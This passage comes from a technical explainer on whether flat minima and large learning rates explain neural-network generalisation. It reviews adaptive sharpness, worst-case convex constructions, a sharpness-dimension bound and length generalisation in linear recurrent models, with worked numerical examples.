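One reply is to define sharpness so that rescaling cannot change it. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) defines it as the smallest sum of Hessian eigenvalues over all rescalings, which is 2 for every row of the table. In *ASAM* (2021), Kwon, Kim and colleagues measure each weight's movement relative to its size, as in the last column, and call this adaptive sharpness.

Kwon and colleagues trained networks with different batch sizes, initial learning rates, weight decays and dropout rates, and ranked them by sharpness and by generalisation gap. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two rankings agree on every pair of networks, and −1 that they disagree on every pair. The correlation was 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness. Switching from ordinary to adaptive sharpness raised the correlation from −0.297 to 0.534 when only weight decay varied, but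 only from 0.563 to 0.577 when only the learning rate varied. Adaptive sharpness mostly improved comparisons between networks with different weight decay, which changes the size of the weights. Among networks that differed only in learning rate, both measures put nearly four pairs in five in the same order as their generalisation gaps.

This evidence came from small image datasets. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptive sharpness on larger models, including 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet with different amounts of data augmentation, weight decay and dropout. The correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. The paper also tested fine-tuned versions of BERT and CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions. In several cases sharper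 minima did better on out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training data.

Confident classifiers appear flatter even by the adaptive measure. Dividing out the scale of the outputs before computing sharpness was meant to correct for this, but the correlation with test error remained poor.

Sharpness did correlate with the learning rate. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the rate could be positively or negatively related to generalisation, depending on the setup. Flat minima will therefore look beneficial where a larger rate helps and harmful where it hurts. This would explain the strong correlations between flatness and generalisation in earlier studies, and it casts doubt on whether flatness is the reason larger rates help.

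### Flat minima that generalise badly

Flat minima can generalise worse than sharp ones even when the loss is convex, where any point with zero gradient is a global minimum. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren prove this in *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2026), using a very strict definition in which a minimum is flat only if the training loss is exactly zero everywhere within some distance ρ of it. They construct a smooth convex problem with a flat minimum whose loss on new data does not shrink as the dataset grows, and a sharp minimum that generalises as well as possible.

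We can build a small case with the same property. Let each example be a list of 10,000 switches, each on with probability one half, and let the model have one weight per switch. The loss on an example is

½ × the sum of max(wᵢ, 0)² over the switches that are on

With ten training examples, about ten of the switches will be off in all of them. If one of these switches has weight 1 and every other weight is −0.01, moving the weights by up to 0.01 in any direction leaves the training loss at exactly zero, so the minimum is flat. But that switch is on in half of all new examples, and the average loss on new examples is 0.25. If all the weights are 0 instead, the loss is zero on every possible example, but the minimum is sharp because raising most of the weights even slightly increases the training loss.

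Flatness is a property of the training loss, so the loss is perfectly flat in parameter directions that don't affect the network's outputs on the training examples, even if they change its outputs on other inputs. Neural shattering is a milder version of the same problem.

Schliserman and colleagues then asked whether algorithms that look for flat minima avoid the bad ones. Sharpness-aware gradient descent finds the point with the highest training loss within a radius r and steps along the gradient from there. They prove that it converges to a flat minimum, but that its loss on new data after T steps can be at least of order

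η²(r − ρ)²T

when r is somewhat larger than ρ. With η = 1 and r − ρ = 0.01, the expression reaches 1 after 10,000 steps. SAM, which approximates the search for the worst point with one step uphill, can fail in the same way and may even end at a sharp minimum. In the same class of problems, ordinary gradient descent and SGD are known to generalise optimally at the standard learning rate for smooth losses, about one over the highest possible curvature.

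These are worst-case constructions, and SAM often improves accuracy in practice. They show that flatness does not guarantee good generalisation, but they don't show how often real networks resemble them.

### A bound for training that never settles

If training at the edge of stability never settles, there is no minimum whose flatness we could measure. Tuci and colleagues instead bound the generalisation gap for the whole set of weights that such a run keeps visiting.

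Their measure, the sharpness dimension, starts from how much each training step stretches or shrinks small differences in the weights. For gradient descent, a direction with curvature λ has a factor of |1 − ηλ|. Take four directions with curvatures 22, 14, 5 and 0, and a learning rate of 0.1:

| Curvature | Factor | Logarithm | Running total, largest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
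| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.51 |
| 14 | 0.4 | −0.92 | −1.43 |

The total stays non-negative for two directions. About a quarter of the third direction's shrinkage uses up the remaining 0.18, so the dimension is about 2.26 out of 4. The general definition averages over random batches and takes the worst case over the set of weights. The main term of the bound grows with the square root of the dimension divided by the number of training examples.

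The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded and changes at a limited rate, that the update rule is smooth, and that training stays within a bounded region. It doesn't show that larger learning rates generalise better. Halving the learning rate in the example lowers the dimension to 1 if the curvatures stay the same, although in a real network the sharpness would probably rise. Each flat direction counts as a full dimension, and a heavily overparameterised network has so many that the bound would exceed the largest possible loss. The bound therefore seems more useful for ranking networks than for guaranteeing how well they generalise.

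Tuci and colleagues trained a network of 12,960 weights on MNIST at 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The sharpness dimension ranked the trained networks by generalisation gap fairly well, and better than the competing measures did. The largest stretching factor alone had a weak negative correlation with the gap. They also trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, from scratch on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. With AdamW, sharper networks had clearly smaller gaps, the opposite of what the flat-minima argument implies.

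### Sequences longer than the training data

In the experiments so far, new data resembled the training data. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, studied how linear recurrent models, such as Mamba, handle sequences longer than those they were trained on. These language models compress earlier input into a fixed-size memory, so they can process long inputs with little compute, but the error of Mamba models rises substantially beyond their training length of 2,048 tokens.

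Their own model is much simpler. At each step it updates a memory h with the latest observation y and predicts the next one:

h ← W₁h + W₂y

prediction = W₃h

Unrolling the first equation shows that the prediction is a weighted sum of past observations. The weight on the observation i steps before the latest is

Mᵢ = W₃W₁ⁱW₂

The training loss on sequences of length T depends only on M₀ to M_{T−1}. Kamber and Parhi prove that if the memory is large enough and the data are varied enough, these terms are the same at every global minimum. Later terms can differ without limit between minima, because the eigenvalues of W₁ can take any values.

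For example, suppose T = 2, each observation is a single number, and the best weights are M₀ = 0.5 and M₁ = 0.25. A memory with two units can produce these weights in several ways. One network uses a single unit that halves at every step. Another uses one unit that has a starting weight of 0.227 and grows by 10% at every step, and a second that contributes 0.273 to M₀ and then vanishes.

| Steps back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
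|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the halving network | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0005 | Almost 0 |
| Weight in the growing network | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.59 | 26.7 |

No training sequence of length 2 distinguishes these networks. On a sequence of 50 observations, however, the second network multiplies the first observation by more than 20, so its predictions are useless.

To see which minima training finds, Kamber and Parhi generated sequences of number pairs from a noisy system with a slowly fading memory. They trained networks with 128 memory units on 16,384 sequences, with T equal to 4, 8 or 16. All runs started from the same weights and used full-batch gradient descent until the training loss was within about 10⁻⁷ of its minimum. The learning rate was constant within each run but differed between runs. They then tested the networks on sequences of 10,000 steps, supplying the true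 observations throughout, and compared them with the Kalman predictor, the best possible predictor for such a system.

The sharpness rose during training and, at large enough rates, hovered around 2/η, a regime called the edge of stability. The two runs at the lowest rates, 0.016 and 0.017, stayed out of this regime and performed close to the Kalman predictor on long sequences. Every run at the edge of stability failed beyond the training length, with its error either settling at a higher level or diverging. Among these runs, larger rates gave flatter minima and worse predictions. Where the errors diverged, they grew faster at larger rates.

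Among the runs at the edge, the measure that increased with the learning rate was the size of the largest eigenvalue of W₁ that inputs can excite and that affects the outputs. It is 0.5 in the halving network above and 1.1 in the growing one. Kamber and Parhi derived an exact formula for the sharpness at any global minimum, which contains only quantities from within the training length. A growing unit that contributes very little over those few steps therefore adds almost nothing to the sharpness, but a contribution that starts at 0.001 and grows by 10% per step reaches about 14 after 100 steps.

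This explains why the stability limit does not exclude such minima, but not why training at larger rates tends to reach them. Kamber and Parhi hypothesise that the flattest minimum with a given largest eigenvalue gets no sharper as that eigenvalue grows, and gets flatter over some range. A high learning rate would then rule out only minima with small eigenvalues, which are the ones that extend safely to longer sequences. They do not prove the hypothesis.

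The theorem for one-input networks has the same gap and does not limit bending beyond the last training point. For transformers, by contrast, Anil and colleagues found in 2022 that larger rates improved length generalisation, as Kamber and Parhi acknowledge. The architecture may explain the difference, since a transformer does not multiply its memory by the same matrix at every step and so cannot fail in this particular way. But the recurrent experiments used a single linear layer and artificial data, and did not vary the learning rate of a Mamba model.

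### Is the learning rate the cause?

In some recent comparisons, including Mehrpanah and colleagues' experiment on small photographs, networks trained with larger learning rates generalised better. The larger rate itself may not be essential, because something else might provide the same benefit.

An explicit penalty seems able to replace batch noise. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with full batches and matched the accuracy of SGD once they added an explicit penalty on the gradient. Smith and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence about the learning rate, because adding their penalty on batch gradients improved accuracy at a low rate. In these cases, a large rate looks like a way to apply, with little computation, a penalty that the designer could also write into the loss. Explicit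 methods can work better, as weight decay did in the ten-input problem with noisy labels.

A large learning rate also moves the weights further in the same number of steps. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, this accounted for most of the difference between the good and bad large-batch runs. When every learning rate gets the same number of epochs, the faster run may therefore do better either because it found a different kind of solution or because the slower one needed more time. Speed probably doesn't explain the whole benefit for image classifiers, though, since Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that training much longer at a low rate was no practical substitute for a high rate.

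In language-model pretraining, most of the text passes through the network only about once. The loss on a fresh batch, measured before the update, therefore estimates the loss on new text from the same source. Apart from duplicated passages, the network cannot have memorised the batch yet, so the generalisation gap is close to zero. A larger learning rate can then improve the loss on similar text only by helping the network learn more from the same data.

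GPT-2 has 124 million weights and WikiText-2 has only about two million words, so the model can memorise the training set, as image classifiers do. The correlations that Tuci and colleagues measured in this setting are therefore weak evidence about pretraining on trillions of tokens.

Higher learning rates don't reliably improve pretraining, as Cai and colleagues found in runs with very high peak rates. But Yano and colleagues found that language models pretrained without a final decay in the learning rate did better after supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers. A model's loss at the end of pretraining is therefore an incomplete guide to which learning rate was best.
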